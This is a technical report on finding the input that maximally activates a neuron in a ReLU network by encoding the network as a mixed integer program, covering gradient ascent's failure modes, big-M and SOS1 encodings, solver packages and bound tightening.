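# Finding the Input That Maximally Activates a Neuron in a ReLU Network with Mixed Integer Programming

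## What it means to find the input a neuron responds to most

A neural network that recognises images consists of many small computing elements called neurons or units. Researchers who want to know what a unit has learned often look for the input that makes it respond most strongly. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind, this search can be written exactly as a mixed integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good general-purpose software exists. On a small network, that software returns the best input and a proof that no other input does better. In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) did this for the hidden units of a small classifier of handwritten digits.

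### Units, layers and ReLU

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. The input is a list of numbers: a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, g. The ReLU then replaces a negative g by zero and leaves a positive one alone, which gives the activation, h:

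$$g = w \cdot x + b, \qquad h = \max(0, g)$$

Units in the second layer do the same with the activations of the first layer, and so on up to the output layer. The layers before the output layer are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during the later search for the input that activates a unit most.

A unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. For all inputs that share one pattern of active units, the inactive units contribute nothing and the active ones pass on their weighted sums. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so over these inputs the whole network is a single affine function of the pixels (a weighted sum plus a constant). *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this geometry, calls such a set of inputs a linear region. The weights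 of the affine function change from one region to another. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and the exact method depends on this property.

A network with a single input x, between 0 and 1, is enough to show what can go wrong in a search. Let two hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1 - 4x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 4x - 2)$$

and let the unit we care about have g = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. At x = 0 its activation is 0.5. The activation drops to zero at x = 0.125, stays at zero until x = 0.625, and then climbs to 1.5 at x = 1. The input this unit responds to most is therefore x = 1. Here one can simply draw the graph. With 784 pixels one can't.

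### Activation maximisation

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the question of which input a neuron responds to most back to neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded cells in its visual cortex, and found one that fired for edges at particular orientations. The direct equivalent for an artificial network is to run a large image collection through it and keep the images that activate a neuron most. Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with this method. If a neuron fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether it responded to the bird or the branch, and the collection may not contain an image that would settle this.

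Synthetic images avoid the second problem, and there is some biological evidence that they can produce stronger responses than photographs do. *BOLDreams* (2025), a paper on models of the human visual cortex, cites work on mice in which synthesised images activated the target cells significantly more strongly than the best images from a dataset.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, dropped the restriction to existing images and posed the search as an optimisation problem, which they named activation maximisation. Write θ for the weights and biases, and h with subscripts i and j for the activation of unit i in layer j. They look for

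$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} \; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

that is, the input x, among all inputs of a fixed length ρ, at which the activation is largest. Some limit of this kind is necessary, since a piecewise linear function can often rise forever as the pixel values grow. Their case for looking at such an input was modest: it could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". For a unit in the first layer the answer is just the unit's weights, scaled to length ρ. For deeper units there is no such formula and one has to search.

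Their wording needs some translation. By "activation" they mean the weighted sum plus the bias, which is the pre-activation g above, and their networks used sigmoid units, whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve. For a ReLU unit the difference between maximising g and maximising h is small: if g is positive anywhere, the same inputs maximise both. If g is never positive then h is zero everywhere, and every input ties for best. Fischetti and Jo also chose a different limit on the input. They let each pixel take any value between 0 and 1, which is a limit that linear constraints can express, while a fixed length is not. Writing X for whatever set of inputs the search may choose from, the general problem is

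$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; h(x)$$

and any input that solves it is a maximiser of the unit.

### Gradient ascent and where it stops

Erhan and colleagues searched by gradient ascent. Start from a random image, compute how the activation would change with a small change in each pixel, move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeat:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial h(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

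with ε a small step size. The computation is nearly the one that trains the network, except that the pixels move and the weights stay put. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the fixed length after every step, tried nine random starts for each unit and kept the best result. (On their small images most starts ended at roughly the same pattern.)

Gradient ascent is still the usual method. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, run 1,000 steps of it on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, and they say they are looking for a local maximum. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method is appealing because it needs only a gradient, which takes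 little compute even in a very large network.

A gradient describes the function only near the current input. In the one-input network above, a search that starts below x = 0.125 moves to x = 0 and stops at an activation of 0.5, a third of the maximum. A search that starts between 0.125 and 0.625, half of the input range, never moves because the gradient there is exactly zero. Following the gradient of g instead of h lets searches that start between 0.5 and 0.625 escape, but not those that start between 0.25 and 0.5, where both hidden units are inactive and small changes to the input don't affect g.

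In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) show the same failures on whole images. Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and they use simple functions whose maximum is known to be an entirely white image. When the function is the sum of ReLU(x) over the pixels, every pixel that starts out negative has a zero gradient, so its value doesn't change.

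A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope s instead of replacing them with zero, fixes that problem but can still leave local maxima. In the next example, each pixel contributes LeakyReLU(x) + LeakyReLU(−px). With p = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a white pixel contributes 0.98, a mid-grey pixel 0 and a black pixel 0.1. Any pixel that starts darker than mid-grey therefore moves to black and stays there. Starting from random noise produces black-and-white speckle, even though the function's best input is an all-white image. Someone shown only the speckle might well conclude that the function detects a strange texture.

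It is harder to say how often gradient search gets stuck in real networks. Linse and colleagues took ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and replaced the gradient with one that doesn't vanish at inactive units. After 500 steps without any smoothing of the images, the mean activation of the class units was about 330, compared with about 300 using the ordinary gradient, so the ordinary search had not reached the maximum. But the comparison doesn't show whether that search was stuck or just slow, and nobody knows the true maximum in either case. Fischetti and Jo report, without figures, that their own preliminary gradient search often failed to find any input with an activation above zero.

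One workaround, used by the Python library visual, is to pass a substitute gradient back through a layer of ReLUs when the true gradient is zero, during the first 16 steps only. This gets a stalled search moving, but the search can still end at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

### Linear programs, integer variables, branch and bound

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Every local maximum is also a global maximum, and solvers can find the best solution and prove that it is optimal, even with many thousands of variables.

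Inside one linear region, finding the input a unit responds to most is a linear program. The unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the limits on the pixels are linear, as are the conditions that keep each ReLU's pre-activation on the same side of zero. One exact method would be to solve a linear program for every pattern of active and inactive units and keep the best answer, but the number of patterns grows too quickly. A network with 24 ReLUs has up to 2²⁴ patterns, or about 17 million, and one with 70 ReLUs has up to 2⁷⁰, which is more than 10²¹. Many of these patterns correspond to no input, but the rest are still too many to check one by one.

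A mixed integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can cover every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in a single problem. Each ReLU gets a binary variable z, which equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive, and linear constraints tie z to what the unit computes. The solver chooses the pixels and the pattern together.

Solvers do this by branch and bound. The solver first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program called the LP relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution the original problem allows, so its optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum. Running any actual image through the network gives a lower bound, because the activation it produces is attainable. If the upper bound is above the lower bound, the solver picks a z with a fractional value, splits the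 problem into one part with z = 0 and another with z = 1, and computes a new upper bound for each. A part whose upper bound is no higher than the best lower bound so far cannot contain a better input, so the solver discards it and every pattern inside it. The difference between the highest remaining upper bound and the best lower bound is the optimality gap. A gap of zero proves that no input activates the neuron more than the best one found.

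The one-input network shows this on a small scale, even with looser upper bounds than a solver would compute. Taken separately, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ at most 2, so g = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 can't exceed 2.5. Splitting on whether the second hidden unit is active gives tighter bounds. If it is inactive, h₂ = 0 and g is at most 0.5. If it is active, x is at least 0.5, which forces h₁ to zero, and g is at most 1.5. Running x = 1 through the network gives exactly 1.5, which the inactive case can't reach and the active case can't exceed. This proves that x = 1 is the maximiser, without relying on a search's starting point.

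Discarding groups of ReLU activation patterns works well only when the upper bounds on the neuron's activation within those groups are low. In the worst case, the solver has to search an enormous number of patterns, so the exact method is practical only for small networks.

A proof of optimality makes the resulting picture easier to interpret. If gradient ascent returns something like television static, either the unit responds most to static or the search failed, and the picture alone isn't enough to determine which. If the static is proven optimal, the explanation must lie in the unit, the rest of the network, or the choice of X. The proof is just as useful when the maximum is zero, because it shows that no allowed input activates the unit, whereas a gradient search that ends at zero may only have started in a bad place.

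### Where the method came from

Fischetti and Jo posted their paper in December 2017 and published a journal version in 2018. They did not claim the encoding as their own. Serra and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, had independently proposed a similar one to count a network's linear regions, and Fischetti and Jo followed that work when designing their digit classifier. Earlier the same year, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, had used mixed integer programs to compute how large an input disturbance a classifier tolerates. Huchette and colleagues also list Lomuscio and Maganti, and Tjeng and colleagues, among the early users; both groups wanted to verify that a network behaves as it should over a set of inputs. As far as Fischetti and Jo knew, nobody had yet used the encoding to find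 the input that maximally activates a single unit. The inputs they found were provably optimal and showed no recognisable pattern.

To repeat the exercise on another network, one proceeds in this order:

1. Take the trained network, choose a unit, and choose the input set X.
2. Write every ReLU that feeds the unit as linear constraints with one binary variable, and make the unit's pre-activation the quantity to maximise.
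3. Compute the range that each unit's pre-activation can take over X, since narrow ranges give low ceilings.
4. Run the solver until the gap is zero, or stop it early and record the gap.
5. Run the resulting input through the original network to check the activation, and then look at the picture.
6. If the picture is unreadable, restrict X to inputs that a person could read and solve again.
7. If the network is too large for step 4 to finish, settle for a good input and a ceiling on how much better any other could be.

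## Writing the search as a mixed integer program

A ReLU network computes only weighted sums and max(0, g). A linear program can include the weighted sums directly, but not max(0, g), which is nonlinear. Writing the search as a mixed integer program therefore means replacing each max(0, g) with linear constraints and a binary variable, then choosing the quantity to maximise.

A network with two inputs is small enough to write out in full. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let two hidden units feed a target unit:

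$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad g = 4h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$$

The first hidden unit is active when the inputs add up to more than 1.5, the second when x₁ is larger than x₂. At the corners of the input square the network computes:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

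The maximum of g over the whole square is 1.5, at (1, 1). One can check this without a solver because h₁ and h₂ enter g with positive weights. That makes g a convex function, and a convex function on a square always reaches its maximum at a corner. (An image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and most networks aren't convex anyway, so the trick ends here.)

Gradient ascent usually misses this maximum. At (0, 1) the hidden pre-activations are −0.5 and −1, so both units are off and stay off under any small change to the inputs. The gradient of g is therefore zero, and a search that starts there never moves. At (1, 0) only the second hidden unit is active. The gradient points toward larger x₁ and smaller x₂, but both are already at their limits, so (1, 0) is a local maximum with g = 0.5. Along the edge from there to (1, 1), g falls to 0 at x₂ = 0.5 before rising to 1.5. With a random starting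 point and small steps, the search has a 7 in 16 chance of never moving, a 7 in 16 chance of ending at (1, 0), and a 1 in 8 chance of finding the maximum.

### Encoding one ReLU

Fischetti and Jo start by splitting the pre-activation into a positive part h and a negative part s:

$$g = h - s, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad s \ge 0$$

If g = 2, the intended split is h = 2 and s = 0. If g = −0.5, it is h = 0 and s = 0.5. But these constraints alone don't enforce the intended split, because adding the same amount to h and s leaves their difference unchanged. At (0, 1), the first hidden unit has a pre-activation of −0.5, so h₁ = 100 with s₁ = 100.5 satisfies the constraints, as does h₁ = 0 with s₁ = 0.5. A solver that maximises 4h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 would therefore raise h₁ without limit. Fischetti and Jo reject penalising the sum h + s as a fix, because the penalty would also pull the pre-activations towards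 zero, and the program would no longer describe the same network.

The missing condition is that at least one of h and s must be zero. As an equation this is h · s = 0, which multiplies two variables and so isn't linear. A binary variable z expresses the same condition through two implications:

$$z = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; s \le 0, \qquad\qquad z = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h \le 0$$

When z = 1, s is zero and h equals g, so g cannot be negative. When z = 0, h is zero and s equals −g, so g cannot be positive. If g is zero, both values of z work and h is zero. Fischetti and Jo give z the opposite meaning. This report follows *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019), which sets z = 1 for an active unit and otherwise uses the same model.

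Optimisers call such implications indicator constraints, and modern solvers accept them as written. To turn them into ordinary linear constraints, one needs two numbers L and U such that L ≤ g ≤ U for every allowed input. Then

$$h \le U z, \qquad\qquad s \le -L\,(1 - z)$$

These are the big-M constraints. With z = 1, the first reads h ≤ U, which excludes nothing because g never exceeds U, and the second reads s ≤ 0. With z = 0 the first forces h to zero and the second excludes nothing. Many papers leave out s. Substituting s = h − g gives their version:

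$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge g, \qquad h \le g - L\,(1 - z), \qquad h \le U z$$

(Anyone copying the constraints from Turner, Chmiela and colleagues (2023), in *PySCIPOpt-ML*, should know that the last inequality appears there with its sign reversed. Their numerical example has it the right way round.)

Constants that are too small give wrong answers. Suppose we set U = 0.3 for the first hidden unit of the example, whose pre-activation reaches 0.5. The constraint h₁ ≤ 0.3 would exclude every input with x₁ + x₂ above 1.8, including (1, 1). The solver would return (1, 0.8) with g = 0.9 and a proof of optimality. Running that input through the network would not reveal the mistake, because g is 0.9 there.

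Constants that are too large don't change the maximum in exact arithmetic, but they weaken the solver's upper bounds and can cause numerical errors. Solvers normally allow small tolerances, so they may accept z = 0.000001 as zero. Turner and colleagues show that if L and U are minus and plus one billion, the constraint h ≤ Uz then allows a unit whose pre-activation is 0 to output up to 1,000. They add that this is uncommon in practice, because solvers usually fix a binary variable at exactly 0 or 1 while branching. Still, it is a good reason to run the final input through the original network and compare the neuron's activation with the solver's value.

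Turner and colleagues avoid the constants by keeping the split g = h − s and declaring h and s a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1), which means that at most one of them may be nonzero. This encoding is valid even when g has no known range, but the LP relaxation drops the SOS1 condition, so the solver has to enforce it entirely by branching. Indicator constraints also need no explicit constants, though solvers often convert them into big-M constraints internally, and Fischetti and Jo warn that models with indicator constraints tend to be very hard to solve. In activation maximisation the inputs nearly always have limits, so L and U are available and big-M is the natural choice.

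### The two-input network written out

The pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5 over the input square, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, happen to use the first of these units as an illustration, with the same constants. The complete program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
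\text{maximise}\quad & 4h_1 + h_2 - 0.5 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_1 + x_2 - 1.5 = h_1 - s_1 \\
& x_1 - x_2 = h_2 - s_2 \\
& 0 \le h_1 \le 0.5\,z_1, \qquad 0 \le s_1 \le 1.5\,(1 - z_1) \\
& 0 \le h_2 \le z_2, \qquad\quad\; 0 \le s_2 \le 1 - z_2 \\
& 0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad\quad\; 0 \le x_2 \le 1 \\
& z_1, z_2 \in \{0, 1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The program has six continuous variables and two binary ones. At the input (0, 1), where gradient ascent was stuck, the two equations are −0.5 = h₁ − s₁ and −1 = h₂ − s₂. Setting z₁ = 1 would force s₁ to zero and h₁ to −0.5, which violates the constraint h₁ ≥ 0, so z₁ must be 0. The same reasoning gives z₂ = 0. Therefore h₁ = h₂ = 0 and g = −0.5, as in the network. At (1, 1), the program gives z₁ = 1 and h₁ = 0.5. The second hidden unit's pre-activation is zero, so z₂ may be 0 or 1, and g is 1.5 in both cases.

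The solver treats (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) like any other candidates. The next section shows how it finds the maximum.

### A unit in layer k

For a larger network the same constraints repeat for each ReLU. Number the layers from 1, write h⁽⁰⁾ for the input x, and let the target be a unit in layer k with weights w and bias b. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, state the program in essentially this form:

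$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i w_i\, h_i^{(k-1)} + b \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_j W_{ij}^{(l)} h_j^{(l-1)} + b_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} - s_i^{(l)} \\
& 0 \le h_i^{(l)} \le U_i^{(l)} z_i^{(l)}, \qquad 0 \le s_i^{(l)} \le -L_i^{(l)} \left(1 - z_i^{(l)}\right) \\
& z_i^{(l)} \in \{0, 1\} \qquad \text{for every unit } i \text{ in layers } l = 1, \dots, k-1 \\
& h^{(0)} = x \in X
\end{aligned}
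$$

Here W⁽ˡ⁾ contains the weights of layer l. X can be any set of inputs defined by linear constraints, and for now it is the set of images with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The constraints stop at layer k − 1 because the target receives no input from later layers or from the other units in layer k. Fischetti and Jo's digit classifier has three hidden layers of eight ReLUs, so a target in the third hidden layer needs 16 binary variables, one in the second needs eight, and one in the first needs none. With no binary variables, the program is a linear program that can be solved directly by setting each pixel to 1 where the target's weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative.

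Some binary variables in layer k − 1 are also unnecessary. If a unit there has a negative weight into the target, maximizing the target pushes the unit's h as low as possible. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g stop it at max(0, g), the correct value, so the unit needs no z. A unit with a positive weight needs a z, because maximizing the target would otherwise make its h too large. Both hidden units in the two-input example have positive weights.

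Once the input is fixed, every other variable has only one possible value, apart from the z of a unit whose pre-activation is exactly zero. The program therefore reproduces the network without approximation, and every image in X gives a feasible solution. Running the image through the network and recording h, s and z for each unit gives values that satisfy all the constraints, so one pass is enough to find a starting point. Fischetti and Jo contrast this with other programs built on big-M constraints, where finding any feasible solution can be hard.

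A good starting input helps because it gives the solver a high lower bound. Fischetti and Jo suggest finding one with a fast method such as gradient search, then using the solver's own heuristics to look for better inputs near it. Another option is to start from the training image that activates the target most.

Choosing values for the z variables first, however, can leave no feasible input. In the one-input network of the previous section, z₁ = 1 requires x ≤ 0.25 and z₂ = 1 requires x ≥ 0.5, so no input satisfies both.

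### What to maximise

The program maximises the target's pre-activation g instead of its activation h, the original objective. This saves a binary variable, because the program doesn't have to encode the target's own ReLU.

Choosing between g and h as the objective affects the result only for a unit that never fires. For such a unit, every image maximises h, so the solver may return any of them, and the result is not worth interpreting. Maximising g instead gives a negative number, which proves that the unit never fires and shows how close it comes to firing.

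Units like this do occur. Serra and colleagues maximise and minimise the pre-activation of each unit to find and delete those that are inactive for every input, as well as active units that other units make redundant. On digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained with the mild penalty on large weights that gave the best accuracy, their method removed an average of about 19 units from the first layer and 11 from the second. It removed none from networks trained without the penalty. Checking whether a unit ever fires doesn't require the exact maximum, so they stop the solver as soon as its upper bound on g falls below zero or it finds an input that makes g positive.

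The objective can be any weighted sum of the program's variables, such as several units' activations added together or one unit's activation minus another's. Fischetti and Jo's general model also allows a weight on each z, so the objective can include a small penalty for each active unit.

Output units of a classifier need more care. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the raw score aᵢ of each class i (its logit) into a probability:

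$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The exponentials have no exact linear form, so the softmax is usually dropped and the logits are used instead. Huchette and colleagues note that this doesn't affect the result in verification, where the question is which of two classes scores higher, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. In activation maximisation, however, the image with the largest logit for "3" may not have the highest probability for "3", since the probability also depends on the other logits. With two classes, logits of 5 and 6 give the first class a probability of 0.27, while logits of 3 and 0 give it 0.95.

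To find an image that the network confidently classifies as a "3", one should maximise the lead of the logit a₃ over the largest other logit. This means adding a variable t and maximising it subject to t ≤ a₃ − aⱼ for every other class j. Alternatively, one can keep a₃ as the objective and require a minimum lead as a constraint. Fischetti and Jo did something similar when they searched for images that fool their classifier, requiring the chosen digit's output to be at least 20% larger than any other.

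### Convolution, pooling and other piecewise linear layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at each position in an image. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum in which most weights are zero, so it fits the program without new kinds of constraints. The ReLUs that follow get one binary variable each, as before. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their mean, is also a weighted sum. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer and add it back later, add terms to a sum.

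Max pooling keeps the largest value in each patch, so it involves a choice. For m = max(y₁, …, yₜ), one introduces a binary variable for each candidate:

$$m \ge y_i, \qquad m \le y_i + M_i\,(1 - z_i) \quad (i = 1, \dots, t), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i = 1$$

The first set of constraints keeps m at or above every candidate yᵢ. Exactly one zᵢ equals 1, and for that candidate m ≤ yᵢ, so m equals that yᵢ, which must be the largest. The constant Mᵢ must be at least the largest possible gap between m and yᵢ.

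The number of binary variables grows quickly. A two by two patch needs four, and a 28 by 28 grid of values contains 196 such patches, so a single pooling layer needs 784 binary variables on top of those for the ReLUs. When the pooling comes directly after the ReLUs, one can merge the two steps, because the largest of max(0, y₁), …, max(0, yₜ) is max(0, y₁, …, yₜ). Treating zero as a fifth candidate for the maximum reduces the binary variables per patch from eight to five.

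Other piecewise linear functions can also be encoded this way. A leaky ReLU with slope ε has the output h − εs, using the same split into h and s, and still needs only one z. The hard tanh equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. It can be written as −1 + max(0, g + 1) − max(0, g − 1), which uses two ReLUs.

### Functions with no exact encoding

Linear constraints with a finite number of binary variables can only describe shapes made of finitely many flat pieces. They therefore can't exactly encode curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models.

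Replacing a transformer's GELUs with ReLUs would not make it piecewise linear, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear either. Attention computes scores by multiplying pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, passes the scores through a softmax, and multiplies the results by a third quantity that depends on the input. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of a layer's values.

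Grimstad and Andersson point out that a mixed integer linear program can include such functions only through piecewise linear approximations. The proof of optimality then applies to the approximate network, and extending it to the original requires a bound on the approximation error. Other solvers handle nonlinear constraints directly and still prove global optimality. Turner and colleagues use one of these, SCIP, for sigmoid and tanh. However, the search may not finish. Gurobi's package for embedding networks doesn't support the sigmoid, and when a user on Gurobi's forum asked what to use instead, the reply was that generating a model with sigmoids is feasible, but that it is uncertain how large a model the solver could then handle.

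### Software that generates the program

Several packages read a trained network and generate these constraints automatically. In *MathOptAI.jl*, Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025) compare five of the most developed. The table below is drawn from their comparison, which they updated in 2026.

| Package | Language | Solvers | Convolution, max pooling | Sigmoid, tanh | GELU, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
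| OMLT | Python | many | yes | yes | no |
| Gurobi Machine Learning | Python | Gurobi | no | no | no |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | Python | SCIP | no | yes | no |
| GAMSPy | Python | many | yes | yes | no |
| MathOptAI.jl | Julia | many | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" for one of the smooth functions means that the package can formulate the function for a nonlinear solver, but the function is still nonlinear.

All five packages connect a network's inputs to its final outputs, but the target of activation maximisation is usually a unit in the middle. The simplest solution is to cut the network first. The shortened network consists of layers 1 to k − 1 followed by a linear layer that has the target's weights and bias and a single output, g. This leaves out the other units of layer k, the later layers and any final softmax. With Gurobi's package, the user then creates 784 variables bounded between 0 and 1,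 passes them and the shortened network to the function add_predictor_constr, and maximises the output variable.

The packages accept different kinds of networks. According to its documentation, *Supported Regression models*, Gurobi's package accepts PyTorch and Keras networks only if they consist of dense layers and ReLUs, and networks in the exchange format ONNX only if they are strictly sequential, with no skip connections. Convolutions and skip connections both have exact encodings, so these are limits of the software. A user could rewrite a small convolutional layer as a dense one with many zero weights. OMLT reads sequential Keras models and general ONNX models, and passes them to the modelling language Pyomo, which works with many solvers.

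PySCIPOpt-ML has the advantage of using an open-source solver, and it lets the user choose between the big-M and SOS1 encodings. According to PySCIPOpt-ML's *Supported ML Models*, a user can handle a final softmax by declaring the network a classifier, which sets the output variable to 1 for the highest-scoring class and 0 for the rest. This is sensible for most purposes, but maximising this output returns an arbitrary image from the class. Removing the softmax and maximising the logit avoids this.

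MathOptAI.jl is the newest of the five. Dowson, Kof and Parker (2026) announced its first full version on 31 August 2026 in *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released*. Their example network resembles a digit classifier, with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, 32 ReLUs, ten outputs and a softmax. By default the package writes a ReLU as max(0, g) for nonlinear solvers, so a user who wants a mixed integer program must choose another encoding, such as SOS1.

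The package can also treat the network as a black box that returns values and gradients. Dowson and colleagues report that this works for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but it rules out global solvers, which need the constraints written out explicitly. That leaves local search, which has the same risk of stopping at a point like (1, 0).

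## Bounding every unit and solving to proven optimality

How quickly a solver can prove that an input is the maximiser depends heavily on the constants L and U in the big-M constraints. If these constants are loose, the solver may have to examine nearly every activation pattern. Much of the practical work is therefore computing a narrow range for each unit before the main solve.

### Why loose constants ruin the relaxation

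Once z may take fractional values, a ReLU in the program no longer has to output max(0, g). Two constraints still limit h from above:

$$h \le Uz, \qquad h \le g - L\,(1 - z)$$

Raising z loosens the limit on the left and tightens the one on the right. The largest possible h is where the two meet, at z = (g − L)/(U − L), which gives

$$\max(0, g) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{U\,(g - L)}{U - L}$$

On a graph of h against g, these limits enclose a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U), so the usual name, which Huchette and colleagues also use, is the triangle relaxation. The real ReLU follows the two lower sides, while the relaxed one may be anywhere in the triangle. The error is largest at g = 0, where the real output is zero and the relaxed output can be as high as −LU/(U − L).

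For the second hidden unit of the two-input network, g lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxed unit can output 0.5 when it should output 0. If the constants are −10 and 10 instead, it can output 5. In general, constants of −M and M let a unit output M/2 when it should output 0. The next layer multiplies these errors by its weights and sums them, and its own relaxed ReLUs add more error.

Even the best constants leave some error. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that the triangle is as tight as possible only if nothing is known about g except its range. In a network more is known, because g is a weighted sum of inputs that are themselves bounded. For example, a unit that adds half of the 784 pixels and subtracts the other half has exact constants of −392 and 392. On an all-white image its pre-activation is 0, so it outputs 0, but the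 relaxation allows an output of 196. Anderson and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the error can be arbitrarily large.

### Three ways to compute the constants

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest. Suppose each input hⱼ of a unit lies between ℓⱼ and uⱼ. The weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, so

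$$U = b + \sum_j \max(w_j \ell_j,\; w_j u_j), \qquad L = b + \sum_j \min(w_j \ell_j,\; w_j u_j)$$

The first layer's inputs are pixels, and each pixel can take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Some image therefore attains each limit, so the range is exact. The activation lies between max(0, L) and max(0, U), and applying the same formulas to these bounds gives the ranges for the next layer.

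From the second layer on, the ranges are usually too wide. In the two-input network, h₁ reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at (1, 1), and h₂ reaches its maximum of 1 only at (1, 0). Interval arithmetic combines the two maxima anyway and gives the target's g = 4h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 an upper bound of 2.5, when the true maximum is 1.5. Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) finds that the constants typically grow exponentially with depth.

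Bounds computed with linear programs account for the inputs that units share. Each unit needs two programs, one to maximise g and one to minimise it over the LP relaxation of all earlier layers. For the target in the two-input network, this lowers the upper limit from 2.5 to 2.0. The programs for units in the same layer differ only in their objectives. *Constrained Discrete Black-Box Optimization using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2021) notes that an LP solver can therefore start each one from the solution of the previous one.

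Plate and colleagues measured the benefit of this tightening on 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 units, trained to imitate functions of two variables. Gurobi had to find the input that gave the lowest output. This is activation maximisation of an output unit with the sign reversed, but with two inputs instead of 784. Linear programs cut the average width of the ranges to 54% of what interval arithmetic gave. Among the problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of ranges, solution times fell to 57% of those with interval arithmetic. But the number of problems solved within the 300-second limit rose only from 911 to 912.

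Fischetti and Jo use a method that keeps the binary variables and takes more computation. They go through the network layer by layer. For each unit, they remove every other unit in its layer and everything in later layers, then solve the remaining mixed integer program twice, once to maximise h and once to maximise s, the negative part of the pre-activation. The two results become the constants U and −L. All earlier layers have tight constants by the time the pass reaches a layer, so the solver never works with loose ones. Units in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a cluster of computers can process them in parallel.

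If any of these programs takes too long, one can stop it early and use the solver's upper bound as the constant. The best value found so far isn't a valid constant, because it may be below the true maximum.

Maximising h for a unit in layer k over layers 1 to k − 1 is activation maximisation. The tightening pass therefore finds the maximum activation of each unit it processes and the input that attains it. This pass makes up most of the experiment in a study of all the hidden units in a small network. Fischetti and Jo suggest saving the bounds to a file for later use, and saving the inputs as well makes sense.

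Plate and colleagues leave the method out of their comparison because solving the extra mixed integer programs quickly takes more time than it saves later. That is a good reason when the network is one component of a larger problem to be solved once, but it matters less when one wants the solutions to the extra programs themselves. Someone interested in a single unit in layer k can still use linear programs for the earlier layers and solve a mixed integer program only for that unit.

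### Units that need no binary variable

If a unit has L ≥ 0, it is active for every allowed input, so h = g and z = 1. If U ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) calls an always-active unit stable active and fixes its binary variable in advance. One can delete an always-inactive unit from the program. Both changes are exact, and each removes one binary variable, which halves the number of patterns the solver may have to consider in the worst case. Plate and colleagues note that when every unit in a layer is stable, one can merge the layer into the next by multiplying their weight matrices.

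More units can be identified as stable when the ranges are tighter. In the same 1,080 networks, computing the ranges with linear programs instead of interval arithmetic raised the share of units identified as stable by 5.5 percentage points on average.

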